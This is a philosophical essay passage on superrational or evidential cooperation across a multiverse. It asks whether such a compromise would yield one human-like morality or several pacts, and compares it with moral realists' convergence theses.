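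Disagreement within countries can be large too. *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness* (2025) analyses surveys of 7,443 students and of 640,178 people in nationally representative samples. In every dataset, at least 25% of respondents valued nature over humans, while about 35% valued humans over nature. National characteristics explained only 5–7% of the variation in the moral worth people assigned.

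One of the clearest agreements across countries is on a kind of moral judgement that fits poorly into the compromise. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) tested how people judge sacrificing one person to save several in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*. The University of Waikato's *Evaluating the morality of actions found to be culturally universal* gives the sample as 27,502 people in 45 countries. People's verdicts depended on whether the person acting intended the death and whether he used physical force. These are facts about how someone acts, and they can differ even when the outcome is the same. Distant participants could take such facts into account only to the extent that people also care how others act.

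Humans thus agree much more about which considerations matter than about how much they matter. Agreement about which considerations matter is enough for Critch's focal verdicts, such as that lying is bad, but a weighted sum also requires agreement about how much each one matters.

### What one planet can show

Hundreds of human societies are still a sample of only one species. Their members share the same ancestors, brains and long childhoods, so a rule found in all of them could come from something peculiar to humans.

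Learning that one species has a moral trait is only weak evidence that the trait is common among intelligent species. Suppose someone considers every frequency from 0% to 100% equally likely, then learns that one species has the trait. Her best estimate of the frequency rises from a half to two thirds, but she should still give a one in four chance that fewer than half of all intelligent species have it. Even this overstates the evidence, since we usually ask about a trait only because humans have it.

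The sample shows that certain values are possible, and a large enough universe will also contain many variations on them. Oesterheld imagines a planet where the Bible requires fasting during Ramadan. Many people on Earth follow the Bible or the Quran and few follow a mixture, but this is partly an accident of history, and people on other planets may follow such mixtures.

Oesterheld sketches two maps of the possible values. On one, the values that agents actually hold form small clusters separated by large empty spaces. On the other, they fill one compact region, more densely in some parts than in others. Neither map is based on data. Both are relevant to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that human values are fragile. He worries that a powerful machine that understood everything we value except our dislike of boredom might replay a single perfect experience forever.

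If the clustered map is right and other species' values are as fragile as human values, a slightly mistaken attempt to help would serve nobody, whereas on the compact map it would probably serve someone with slightly different values. Oesterheld also doubts that values are that fragile, since a world of repetitive happiness would still be much better than one full of suffering.

Cooperation is easier when different civilizations' values are close together, but that doesn't mean the resulting morality would resemble human morality. Human values might be near the edge of the range, and nobody on Earth can locate its centre from human values alone.

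### Why the result might look human

Some evolutionary pressures probably apply far beyond Earth. On conventional views of the multiverse, almost all its inhabitants evolved or descend from beings that did. Social animals gain from returning favours and restraining cheats, so Oesterheld is reasonably confident that many extraterrestrials care about satisfying the preferences of some others, such as those who can reciprocate. Curry regards moral rules as solutions to problems of cooperation. If other species face the same problems, they may have found similar solutions.

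*Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) explains such rules by a trade-off between efficiency and robustness. If this trade-off arises wherever agents have to cooperate, rigid rules may also be common in moralities elsewhere in the multiverse. The compromise would then reflect only part of those moralities, because the first condition leaves out purely personal duties.

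Values that many participants share also gain influence through the compromise itself. Suppose 100 participants from different nations each give half their concern to welfare everywhere and half to their own nation. A project that improves welfare everywhere serves all of them, while one that helps a single nation serves only one. If the projects are equally valuable to each participant they serve, the first produces 100 times as much total value. Oesterheld therefore expects resources to move from local concerns to common ones.

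Exceptions might include people who care about welfare everywhere only once their own needs are met, and people who care about nothing beyond their nation. The second group would lose from the change, so it would have no reason to join.

This argument favours only part of human morality. Four of Curry's seven rules are about helping one's own family, helping one's own group, deferring to one's own superiors and returning favours. Two species could both follow these rules without caring about each other's families or leaders. Oesterheld, drawing on the psychologist Joshua Greene, makes the same point about loyalty, authority and sanctity. American conservatives, for example, respect their own authorities but not usually those of Iran. That leaves care and fairness from Haidt and Joseph's five concerns, the two that liberals emphasise most.

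Care and fairness are also especially important to the people who have so far taken an interest in superrational cooperation, which is a reason for caution. However, Oesterheld's conclusions partly go against the author's own views. Oesterheld is a utilitarian but describes utilitarians as extreme because they care only about welfare, and suggests persuading them to value other things too.

In practice, humans might also limit the compromise to values they know. In a post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Lukas Gloor proposes starting with value systems found on Earth and weighting each by the number and influence of its supporters who are seriously interested in this kind of cooperation. Surveys of moral intuitions could then help correct for historical accidents. Gloor advises against trying to include everyone because each additional value system takes time to understand, and every participant's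 share of the others' attention shrinks as more join. But if aliens follow the same advice, each planet's version would resemble its own inhabitants' morality rather than one human-like ethic shared everywhere.

### Why the result might look alien

If the sum covers all participants, human values are a tiny part of it. A commenter on *acausal normalcy* calls a person's values "one sample among countless samples" and concludes that they should influence that person's actions only slightly. The same reasoning applies to the values of our whole species.

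In the discussion of *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, one commenter argues that evolution could have produced tool-using omnivores whose social instincts differ from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's. One reply is that our basic drives help to stabilise cooperation, even though evolution could have implemented them in various ways. Both claims can be true, since two species might punish cheats for the same reason but disagree about what counts as cheating.

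*What can we say about the cosmic host* explores similar doubts about an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *AI creation and the cosmic host*. Bostrom uses "cosmic host" for the beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale, which might include galactic civilisations, superintelligences or a god. The post notes that octopuses have dextrous limbs, as humans do, but have followed a very different technological path. It also asks whether play, novelty and meaningful challenge are valuable everywhere or only suit short-lived animals. A digital mind that can copy itself and never had a childhood might not care about them.

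The post proposes a minimal set of norms that reflective, cooperative civilisations might share: keeping beliefs accurate, giving some weight to every being that matters morally, putting the prevention of extreme suffering first, cooperating with similar agents and avoiding irreversible steps. Keeping beliefs accurate and avoiding irreversible steps are useful for almost any goal. Giving weight to every being that matters morally and prioritising the prevention of extreme suffering are much less obviously useful, since a being can plan well and cooperate with its equals without caring about anyone who suffers.

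#### Artificial participants

Many participants may be machines. Oesterheld, in *Values and non-causal reasoning of superintelligent AIs*, expects many long-lasting civilisations to create superintelligences and try to give them their own values. This is difficult, so many of the machines may have a simple approximation of those values instead. According to Issawiki's page on *The Hour I First Believed*, if most civilisations fail to pass on their values, the universal law will reflect goals that looked right to programmers but weren't what anyone wanted. The page predicts that the law would look mostly alien to us.

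Some machines would not meet the conditions for taking part, such as one that learned to care only about its own reward signal and so had little interest in other universes. Human decisions may also correlate less with machines' decisions than with those of other evolved beings, because machines have different minds and face different choices. That could give humans a reason to give machines' values less weight, but machines would have the same reason to discount human values, and the two groups would no longer be maximising the same sum. Oesterheld still thinks that humans should try to cooperate with machines.

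#### Which values gain influence

Popularity is only one source of influence. Gloor lists several others:

- how well other participants know a value system
- how easily they can do something for it
- how much its supporters know about everyone else's values
- how likely its supporters are to think of cooperating in the first place
- how much expertise they have, and how advanced their civilisation is
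- how willing they are to take risks or abandon projects they have already invested in

The first two favour simple views. A stranger can work out what a utilitarian wants from a short description, but would struggle to reconstruct the customs of a particular village. Variance normalisation would correct some of this bias, but participants who are short of time may never notice the rare chances to help values that are hard to serve.

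*Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* applies a similar idea to good and bad futures. Some people think a good future must satisfy many complex human tastes, while suffering alone is enough to make a future bad. If so, far more aliens may share our dislike of suffering than our idea of a good life. Suppose ten times as many do, but their decisions correlate half as strongly with ours. The value of preventing suffering, relative to creating the future we would like, then increases fivefold. The compromise would include a recognisable human concern but give it much more weight than most humans do.

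### Counting beings or superintelligences

In *The Hour I First Believed*, Alexander reaches a familiar human morality with a shorter argument, equating the pact's rule of maximising total utility with the utilitarians' moral law. That total could cover every being or only one superintelligence per universe, and Issawiki's page on the essay describes a problem with each reading.

If every being counts once, those who reproduce fastest gain the most influence. Suppose two species each have a billion members and half the total weight. If one doubles its population ten times, it has 1,024 billion members and 99.9% of the weight. Software that can copy itself could do this far more quickly. The pact adds up goals of any kind, so a species that wanted the universe full of thumbtacks could breed purely to make others produce more of them. A utilitarian might reply that a larger population matters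 more because more welfare is at stake, but the pact would give it more weight even if its goals had nothing to do with welfare.

If each universe's ruling superintelligence counts once, population makes no difference. A superintelligence that serves ten billion people has the same weight as a paperclip maximiser in a universe with no people. Utilitarians would reject this as a way of counting people.

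Alexander gives three reasons why the pact's members would still care about ordinary mortals. Some members will have inherited altruistic values from the species that made them. A superintelligence may also refuse to join unless the others treated its creators well during the time before it existed. Finally, mortals who do what the members want in their own universe may receive help in return, as provisional members. The first two reasons depend on how many superintelligences care about their makers, and the third applies only to mortals who can be useful. Utilitarians think people's welfare matters whether or not these conditions hold.

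Oesterheld usually uses a third method, weighting interests by power. A group then gains no advantage by breeding unless it also gains resources, but a superrational billionaire gets orders of magnitude more weight than a superrational beggar. Oesterheld acknowledges that most people would consider this unethical. Weighting by power is also one reason the compromise differs from preference utilitarianism, which holds that we should satisfy preferences as far as possible, whoever has them.

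### One hundred participants

Even if everyone agreed on how to count, the result would depend on the mix of values. Imagine 100 participants with equal weight who must choose whether to settle empty planets, leave them untouched or cover them with machinery.

Some participants want as many flourishing lives as possible, so they favour settlement. Others want to prevent suffering and oppose settlement because some settlers would suffer, but either of the other policies satisfies them. A third group wants nature left alone. The rest are AIs with goals nobody intended, who want the machinery. To avoid disputes about scales, let each participant's utility be 1 if a policy satisfies them and 0 if it doesn't. Each policy's total utility is then the number of participants it satisfies.

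| Participants who want flourishing lives / no suffering / untouched nature / machinery | Settle | Leave untouched | Build machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 / 20 / 20 / 5 | **55** | 40 | 25 |
| 35 / 40 / 20 / 5 | 35 | **60** | 45 |
| 15 / 10 / 5 / 70 | 15 | 15 | **80** |

All three groups of 100 are impartial and follow the same procedure, but the first would fill the planets with people, the second would protect the planets from people, and the third would turn them into machinery. Some verdicts would be the same for all three groups. If at least one participant objects to pointless cruelty and nobody wants it, their combined preferences will be against it, whatever the mix of participants.

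A small shift in the participants' values can change the choice about the planets. In the first row, if eight of those who want flourishing lives cared about preventing suffering instead, leaving the planets untouched would win by 48 to 47. So to know what the universal morality implies about settling planets, we might have to know the mix of values across the multiverse to within a few percentage points.

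## Whether there would be one coalition or many

In the example of the 100 participants, everyone belonged to the same pact. Alexander expects the same across the multiverse, since he thinks every sane superintelligence would join. But if decisions correlate only within certain groups, agents may form separate pacts, each with its own mix of values and therefore its own compromise.

### What has to correlate

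Cooperation spreads between agents who act for the same reasons. Oesterheld points out that if someone does something only because of a reason X, her action gives her no evidence about agents who don't know or care about X. X can be superrationality itself, so a player who cooperates in the donation game for superrational reasons has no evidence that 19 people who make fun of superrationality will cooperate too.

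The correlation holds between general patterns of reasoning. Suppose a player called Dennis adopts the policy "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The other players have no reason to care about his name, but they may share his wish to profit while everyone else cooperates. His policy is therefore evidence that a player called Dana will adopt the policy "cooperate, unless your name is Dana".

Evidential decision theory works with any goal, so an agent who uses it can want paperclips, art or less suffering. Oesterheld therefore doubts that our decisions correlate only with those of near-copies of ourselves, who would mostly share our values and so have nothing to trade with us.

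This shows that any decision theory can go with any values, but some could still tend to occur together, just as Finnish speakers can have any taste in food but probably eat more rye bread than most people. In the post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Gloor leaves open whether most copies of his decision procedure also share his values. He suggests that people whose goals conflict with other people's may think about cooperation more, and so discover the idea sooner. DiGiovanni expects much stronger correlations among agents with the same values, and thinks this is a problem for humans and early AIs, and probably for advanced superintelligences too.

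### How strong the correlations need to be

Our correlations with most distant agents are probably weak, but Oesterheld replies that there are enough agents to make up for this. Suppose 99.99% of them don't correlate with us at all, but a billion others do, and our cooperation makes each of those one percentage point more likely to cooperate. We should then expect ten million more cooperators. Probably few agents do the opposite of what we do. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C act alike, which limits how much opposition a large group can contain.

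Large numbers don't solve the whole problem, because an agent's decision is also evidence about others who share her values. A game in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* helps show why. Each player has one of two value systems, with equal probability. A player can compromise, which gives 2 units to each value system, or act selfishly, which gives 3 to her own and nothing to the other. Players with the same values always act alike. Suppose at first that players with different values also act alike.

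With only one other player, compromising gives her an expected 4 units and acting selfishly gives 4.5, so she acts selfishly. With ten others, compromising gives 22 (2 from each of the 11 players) and acting selfishly gives 18 (3 from herself and 3 from each of the five others who, on average, share her values), so she compromises.

Now suppose the correlation between players with different values is weaker. With ten others, compromising is worthwhile only if it raises by more than 60 percentage points the probability that players with the other values compromise. As the number of players grows, this threshold falls towards 50 points but never below, because each additional player who shares her values also gives up a unit when she does. A huge population can therefore make up for correlations that are weak with everyone, but not for correlations that are much weaker with players who have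 different values than with those who share hers.

The threshold depends on how much the agents can gain. Here a compromise takes 1 unit from a player's own values and gives 2 to the other's, so the correlation across values must be at least half as strong as the correlation within them. In the earlier example, where a suffering reducer could give up 1 unit to provide 100, it would only need to be a hundredth as strong. If correlations across values are weak, agents would still make small sacrifices that greatly benefit other values, but they would make few other compromises. Each group would in effect give its own values more weight, so the groups would not all maximise the same sum.

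Treutlein also considers agents who are unsure which others reason as they do. In a very large population, it doesn't matter how many reason differently, as long as they are equally common among the holders of each value system. But if an agent suspects that those who reason like her mostly share her values, the effect is the same as if other values were rarer.

In one of Treutlein's models, two value systems have equal resources, and utility grows with the square root of spending. If each agent thinks that half of the other agents hold the opposite value system, trade can raise everyone's expected utility by about 41%. If each thinks only a quarter do, the gain falls to about 5%, and at a tenth it is 0.6%. The gains fall more slowly if utility is logarithmic. Treutlein also proves that if the agents' decisions don't correlate at all, the only equilibrium is for everyone to pursue her own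 values in her own universe.

### Hofstadter's trial

There is a little evidence about how similarly people reason. Hofstadter's *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery* (1983) describes a game he played with 20 friends and colleagues picked for their rationality. Each chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied against each of the other 19. In each pairing, two cooperators earned $3 each, two defectors earned $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator earned $5 while the cooperator earned nothing.

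Fourteen participants defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. If everyone had cooperated, each would have earned $57. Two participants picked at random would have given the same answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if they had all tossed coins. Twenty coin tosses produce a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 about 12% of the time.

The result counts against Hofstadter's idea that rational people will all find the same answer, as they would in arithmetic. But the trial was too small and informal to show much more. The participants all knew Hofstadter, so they were not a random sample even of rational people. Some defectors may have reasoned causally, while others may have understood the case for cooperating but expected most of the group to defect.

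The rate of agreement also doesn't measure the correlation that superrationality requires, which depends on how much a player's own choice should change her expectations about the others' choices. The six cooperators may have reasoned very similarly, and the trial provides no evidence about people who already know the argument.

### Causal decision theorists who rewrite themselves

Superintelligences might agree more than Hofstadter's friends did if better reasoning led them all to the same decision theory. But a machine that starts with causal decision theory may end up with a different theory from the others. It has reason to commit in advance to cooperating with any future copies of itself, as did the agent who knew that someone would copy her overnight.

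Instead of making a separate commitment for each case, the machine can adopt one general rule: from now on, do whatever it would have committed itself to at the moment it adopted the rule. It will then cooperate with copies made after that moment, but not with earlier copies or distant civilisations.

Issawiki's page on *The Hour I First Believed* calls the resulting theory "son-of-CDT" and describes universes run by such machines as isolated "pockets" outside the pact. The pact's members would have no evidential reason to help these machines. The machines would not consider it a mistake to stay out, because joining would cause them no benefit.

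Perhaps following causal decision theory leads to such large losses that no advanced machine would keep it. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a set of answers to common objections, describes a case that Oesterheld and Conitzer published in 2021. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take at most one. She has put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are 75% accurate. Since he can buy only one box, at least one must contain $3. A causal reasoner therefore thinks one of them is worth at least $1.50 on average, and buys it. But the box he buys contains the money only a quarter of the time, so he loses 25 cents on average. If the seller offers the day before to cancel the sale for 20 cents, he will pay, although he could refuse to buy for free.

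A causal reasoner can avoid this loss by making a plan in advance and keeping to it. The case therefore gives the machine another reason to bind its future choices, but no reason to cooperate with civilisations that its commitments can't affect.

### Differences in knowledge and belief

Agents with the same decision theory may still form separate groups because they know different things. A distant superintelligence, for example, may already have worked out what civilisations like ours do. Its own choice then gives it no evidence about ours, as with the player who met the postal worker. Oesterheld notes that even learning that all the others had cooperated would give each player reason to defect.

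Updateless agents can avoid the problem, especially if they become updateless before they learn so much. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* suggests that people who want to cooperate in this way may have to consider when to stop learning about other civilisations.

Agents can also disagree about how strongly their decisions correlate, and may never find out who is right. Suppose Alice decides against making a cooperative commitment because she thinks Bob would not match it, while Bob thinks he would have. Since Alice never makes the commitment, neither can be proved wrong, and they may keep missing such opportunities even if they agree about everything they can check. Treutlein's model avoids this difficulty by assuming that all players have the same beliefs about one another's actions, but he considers this assumption too restrictive unless something, such as repeated interaction,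 brings their beliefs together.

A possible solution is for agents to correlate at a more abstract level. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* proposes that agents in very different circumstances might all notice the option of committing to benefit the combined values of everyone they cooperate with. A commenter objects that an agent's later self will have to carry out the commitment in particular cases, and that what she does then may be evidence only about agents who face similar cases, not about everyone who once considered the commitment.

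### Whether smaller groups would leave

Even agents whose decisions correlate perfectly might prefer a smaller pact. In one of Treutlein's examples, each of three players gets a payoff of 3 units if they all pursue their own values. Players 1 and 2 can help each other and player 3 while giving up little of their own payoff, but player 3 can do little for them.

| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
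|---|---|---|---|
| No pact | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Pact of all three (Nash solution) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.67 |
| Pact of players 1 and 2 only | 5 | 5 | 3 |

The first two players do best by leaving out the third. Treutlein proves that when utilities are additive, there is always an outcome where no group can make all its members better off by leaving. The proof assumes that outsiders respond with efficient agreements of their own and don't make threats. In this example, the last row is such an outcome, but player 3 gets only what she would have had without a pact.

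If outsiders instead go back to pursuing their own values, there may be no stable outcome. In another example, player 3 gets 15 while the other two pursue their separate goals, but only 5 if those two pursue a goal they share. The pair won't accept less than the 8 each they can get from the shared goal, and player 3 won't accept less than 15. No outcome gives all three what they demand.

Agents who choose before learning which position they will occupy have a reason to prefer the wider pact. In the first example, the average over the three positions is about 4.8 with the pact of all three and 4.3 with the pact of two. Oesterheld also warns that someone who finds a trick for excluding others has evidence that others are excluding her. But this gives strong players little reason to include a weak partner if they reason from what they already know about their position, because excluding that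 partner may be evidence only about what other strong players do.

A pact can also include agents who don't all influence one another. Suppose Alice's decision is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Charlie's, and Charlie's is evidence about Alice's. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* concludes that Alice should help Charlie. If she follows a policy of helping the agent whose decision is evidence about her own, Bob will probably follow the same policy and so help her.

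Gloor thinks the widest pact would bring the greatest benefits if agents had unlimited computing power. In practice, he expects them to form clusters around shared priorities. Four value systems might work on one project and four others on another, while a few members of both clusters also work on a third. This could still be a division of labour within a single pact if they all choose their projects by the same impartial rule.

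### Infinite and very varied universes

Agreeing on the terms of a pact is harder in an infinite universe. If every value system has infinitely many supporters, counting them can't show that one is more common than another. Agents could instead measure how common each value system is within larger and larger regions of space. Or they could give less weight to agents who require a longer computer program to single out, but the program's length depends on the programming language. Groups that chose different methods could give very different weights to the same values.

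*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* replies that infinity is a problem for everyone's ethics. That is fair, but a single pact also requires strangers who can't communicate to solve the problem the same way.

A great variety of values could also divide agents. Treutlein leaves open whether values form a fairly small number of clusters or every agent is its own type. In the second case, each agent could understand only a tiny share of the values in the multiverse. Groups that understood different values would then add up different utility functions, even if they all followed the same procedure.

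### What several pacts would mean

If agents formed several pacts, there would be several moralities, each universal only among its members. The three groups of 100 participants could be separate pacts in the same universe. Each pact would be impartial among its own members, and the pacts could disagree about what to do with empty planets without any of them reasoning incorrectly. davidad would identify ethics with the largest coalition, but its size gives an outsider no evidential reason to join if her decisions don't correlate with those of its members.

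Which pact an agent belongs to would depend on how she reasons and what she knows, and not directly on where she lives. Two neighbours might belong to different pacts, each sharing a compromise with beings in distant galaxies, while a third neighbour who follows causal decision theory would belong to neither. All three could still keep their promises to one another, but they would need ordinary reasons to do so, such as affection, the law or the prospect of meeting again.

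## How this differs from the convergence moral realists expect

Suppose one pact did include every superrational agent. Its members would agree on what to pursue, and many moral realists expect rational beings to agree too. Realists think some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone wants, so people who reason well enough might all discover them, as mathematicians discover theorems. Agreeing because everyone discovered the same truths would differ from agreeing through a bargain, even if both led to exactly the same recommendations.

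### Parfit's and Smith's predictions

The British philosopher Derek Parfit raised this hope in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He thought religious belief had held back moral reasoning, and that non-religious ethics was still too young for anyone to predict whether it would end in agreement, as mathematics might. In *On What Matters* (2011), he claimed more confidently that nearly everyone would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, thought carefully about the arguments and were not affected by distorting influences.

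Parfit needed this claim because he thought we recognise moral truths by intuition, somewhat as we see that a step in a proof is valid. If people still disagreed deeply in ideal conditions, each would have to suppose that she had this ability and the others lacked it. He also tried to show that moral theories disagree less than they seem to. On his account, the best versions of Kantian ethics, consequentialism and contractualism (which tests acts by principles nobody could reasonably reject) all condemn the same acts, though for different reasons. Disagreement with thinkers such as Bernard Williams and Sharon Street deeply unsettled Parfit, according to a review of his *On What Matters, Volume III*. In that book he tried to show that several of his opponents were describing the same reality in other terms.

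Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) predicts that rational agents would share desires as well as beliefs. Sobel's *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999) describes Smith's fully rational agent as someone who has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, deliberates correctly, and has desires that form a coherent whole. These conditions don't include kindness or fairness, so if all such agents wanted people to flourish, morality would follow from rationality alone.

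Smith doesn't expect tastes to converge. He prefers beer to wine, but he agrees that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to go to a wine bar. Ideals, unlike tastes, still apply if a person's desires change. In an example Sobel takes from Allan Gibbard, a person who dislikes spinach is willing to eat it later if she comes to like it, but a person who opposes cruelty doesn't want to be cruel later, even if she would want to by then. Rational agents would have to agree about such ideals, and about which preferences are ideals rather than tastes.

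The agreement also has to include every possible agent. Smith explains why in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024). If everyone who exists happened to want only to maximize pleasure in the world, they would agree, but only by accident, because other agents could have wanted something else. Their agreement therefore could not show that pleasure is what matters.

### Rational agents with different ends

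Sobel doubts that such agreement would occur, and he also doubts that reasons depend on it. He prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, and thinks this preference alone gives him a reason to choose it. He finds it hard to believe that he would have no reason even to avoid pain if some other rational agents wanted different things.

Smith's evidence for convergence was that moral arguments tend to produce agreement. Sobel replies that many arguments that produced agreement contained errors, appealed to religious authority or addressed people who were in no position to object. Often the two sides already shared a moral vocabulary. Smith would need historical cases in which good arguments led radically different cultures to agree, and even those cases would involve only humans.

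Sobel also asks how specific the agreement would be. Two people might both want to hear the Rolling Stones album *Exile on Main Street* very loud, or they might share only a wish to hear some music. Perhaps all rational agents want to avoid mistakes, but that shared desire would not settle any moral question.

Street's objection starts from agents with strange but coherent values. Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, which Parfit considered plainly irrational. Street replies that if we imagine this man in full detail, with attitudes that fit together, we may find him very odd without finding any mistake in his reasoning. She says the same of Gibbard's example of a coherent Caligula, who wants only to make other people suffer as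 much as possible. We would have good reasons to stop him, but he could understand all of them and remain unmoved.

Street also argues that evolution and culture can explain our moral beliefs without any reference to moral truths. If such truths exist independently of us, it would be a striking coincidence for evolution and culture to have led us to them. A commenter on Dai's post *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* answers that evolution could acquaint us with moral facts in the same way as physical ones. But an animal that misjudges the edge of a cliff dies because of where the edge is, and it is much less clear how a mistake about a moral truth would affect its survival.

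Smith now concedes that the argument in *The Moral Problem* fails. He imagines two excellent philosophers, a utilitarian called Shinger and a contractualist called Shcanlon. Each studies the other's arguments, finds satisfactory grounds for rejecting them, and ends up with coherent beliefs and desires. We could say which of them reasoned badly only if we already knew what is desirable, which the convergence of ideal reasoners was supposed to establish. Smith had earlier accused Gilbert Harman's successful criminal, who sees no reason to stop harming his victims, of intellectual arrogance for holding out against a consensus, but he admits that he could not define this fault without assuming the answer. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* notes that Smith requires unanimity, so a single fully rational criminal would refute him.

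Smith has since developed another argument, which starts from what it is to be an agent. Just as we can rank parasites by how well they live off their hosts, we can rank agents by how reliably they understand their situation and satisfy their desires. Other agents can interfere with this, and so can an agent's own later self. Smith argues that ideal agents would be more reliable if they all wanted everyone to have the abilities that agents need, and wanted not to interfere with anyone's use of them. He concludes that an agent without these desires is open to criticism. In *The Ethics of Agency* (2025), he derives two moral principles, one similar to a deontological principle and the other to a consequentialist one. Caligula could reply that he would be safer among such agents, but that this doesn't make his own cruelty a defect.

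### What would explain the agreement

The bargaining argument avoids these objections because it doesn't require anyone to give up their goals. It even relies on agents wanting different things. Shinger and Shcanlon can both keep their moral views and look for a compromise that serves each of them better than acting alone.

Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) offers a way to compare this agreement with the one realists expect, which is to ask what best explains each. If physicists on different planets all arrive at the same mass for the electron, the best explanation is that the electron has that mass. Williams accepts that people might one day agree about ethics too, but he doesn't think the best explanation would be that they had discovered how things are. They might agree because they had come to live under similar institutions, for example. So whether agreement is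 evidence of moral truth depends on what produced it.

Superrational agreement has two parts, and Williams's test gives a different result for each. The participants would first have to form the same belief about which compromise is best for them all. If the premises settle the answer, they agree for much the same reason that Hofstadter's schoolchildren get the same answer to a division problem. This part resembles science or mathematics. They would then adopt the compromise as their goal because it serves the values they already have. This second step doesn't require the goal to be worth pursuing for its own sake.

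Even the first part is less like science if several compromises would work equally well and the participants have to rely on a focal point to choose one. The electron had its mass before anyone measured it, but the Eiffel Tower becomes the right place to meet only because people expect one another to go there.

### If the participants were different

The content of the compromise depends on who takes part, as the example of 100 participants choosing what to do with empty planets showed. The compromise could even favour cruelty if 60 of the 100 were coherent Caligulas who each gained as much from the cruelty as each of the others lost, assuming the other 40 gained enough elsewhere to make joining worthwhile. Parfit would say that the suffering is just as bad whatever the mix of participants, and that the 60 Caligulas are wrong about what matters.

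Oesterheld points out that an agent's original values still matter after everyone has adopted the same goal. If m equally powerful civilisations take part, each determines 1/m of the goal, and all of them pursue it. In *The Moral Problem*, by contrast, rational reflection is supposed to lead every agent to the same desires, whatever desires she starts with, so a different mix of agents would arrive at the same desires.

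Realists can also accept that what we should do depends partly on what others want. A realist preference utilitarian might recommend different policies for a population of art lovers and a population of Caligulas, while believing that the principle "satisfy preferences" is true for both. The participants in the compromise also follow one principle that gives different populations different policies. But they have a reason to follow it only as long as they can expect to gain, whereas the realist's principle would still be true for an agent who had nothing to gain from anyone.

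This is also why ultimate values need not change. On Smith's view, an agent who becomes fully rational acquires new desires and keeps them even if she finds herself alone in the universe. Parfit would expect her to see that other people's suffering matters in itself. By contrast, a participant in the compromise would abandon it if she found herself alone.

### Agents who stay out

Realists think moral requirements apply even to people who don't care about them. Smith rejects two earlier theories that base morality on cooperation, because neither meets this condition. In David Gauthier's theory, only people whose intentions are partly visible to others have moral obligations. In Harman's, a speaker's moral claims apply only to people who share certain cooperative intentions with the speaker. Smith objects that this would free many normal adults from obligations, including selfish people so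 powerful that they don't need to cooperate.

The same objection applies to the superrational compromise. A causal decision theorist sees no reason to join, and neither does someone who cares only about her own galaxy. If causal decision theory is wrong, the first agent is mistaken about how to pursue her goals, but the second may have reasoned perfectly and have nothing to gain. This fits Williams's view that an agent has a reason to do something only if she could reach the motivation to do it by sound deliberation from motives she already has.

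Outsiders also lose protection, unless enough participants care about them. Oesterheld gives the example of Alice, a causal decision theorist who would defect even against her own copy. Participants have no superrational reason to help her, however much she can suffer. The same is true of young children, most or all animals, and the many philosophers who reject superrationality. Most people think they all matter morally, and realists such as Parfit would say Alice's pain gives us a reason to help her whether or not anyone cares.

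### Dai's six alternatives

Dai's post *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* helps to place the compromise among philosophers' views about the nature of morality. Dai gives each alternative a rough academic label. The labels distinguish internalists, who think that anyone who recognises a moral truth must be motivated by it to some extent, from externalists, who deny this. The last column shows what multiverse-wide cooperation could add if each alternative were true.

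| Dai's alternative | Dai's label | What a compromise could add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. There are facts about what everyone should value, and most intelligent beings discover them and come to share similar preferences. | Realist and internalist | Little, because beings with the same goals have little to trade |
| 2. There are such facts, but the part of the mind that discovers them has only partial control, so beings share moral values and also keep values of their own. | Realist and externalist | A way to trade over the values they don't share |
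| 3. There are no such facts, but there are facts about how to turn emotions, drives and intuitions into preferences. | Relativist | A common goal based on correctly derived preferences |
| 4. There are no facts of either kind, but each person's reflection leads her to stable values. | Subjectivist | A common goal based on those values |
| 5. Reflection can lead the same person to different values, depending on whether she had coffee first, for example. | Moral anti-realist | A common goal for agents who already have settled preferences, with no clear way to include the rest |
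| 6. There are no normative facts at all, even about what is rational. | Normative anti-realist | Nothing that every rational agent would have to accept |

Dai's first alternative explicitly excludes a "grand acausal bargain" in which most intelligent beings merge their preferences. The list is about what beings should value, while a bargain is a way for them to cooperate whatever they value. The argument for a compromise therefore doesn't require moral realism, and it is most useful if alternative 3 or 4 is true. It does require that there are facts about rationality. If no decision theory is better than the others, as Dai suggests might be true under alternative 6, an agent who refuses to cooperate with her own copy isn't making a mistake.

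We could not tell which alternative is true from widespread agreement alone. As one commenter on the post points out, most intelligent beings might have similar preferences because they evolved in similar ways. They might also have made a bargain, and someone who saw only their behaviour could not easily tell the difference.

### The case for calling it realism

If the compromise is determinate, there is a fact about what it contains. A participant can be wrong about it, and can correct her mistake by studying bargaining theory or how intelligent species evolve. She can't change it by wishing, any more than a single shopper can change the price of bread. Every participant who reasons well enough would reach the same answer, which would tell her how to act. These are some of the features people want from a moral truth.

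Some definitions of realism require little more than this. *Moral realism*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies only two kinds that would clearly affect what altruists should do. One relies on irreducible normative truths, an idea the author thinks doesn't work. The other defines the true morality as what people who want to do the most moral thing would converge on after ideal reflection. The author considers this almost certainly false in its strongest form. A bargain could produce agreement even where reflection does not, but the agents would be pursuing their own values, and some may have no interest in being moral.

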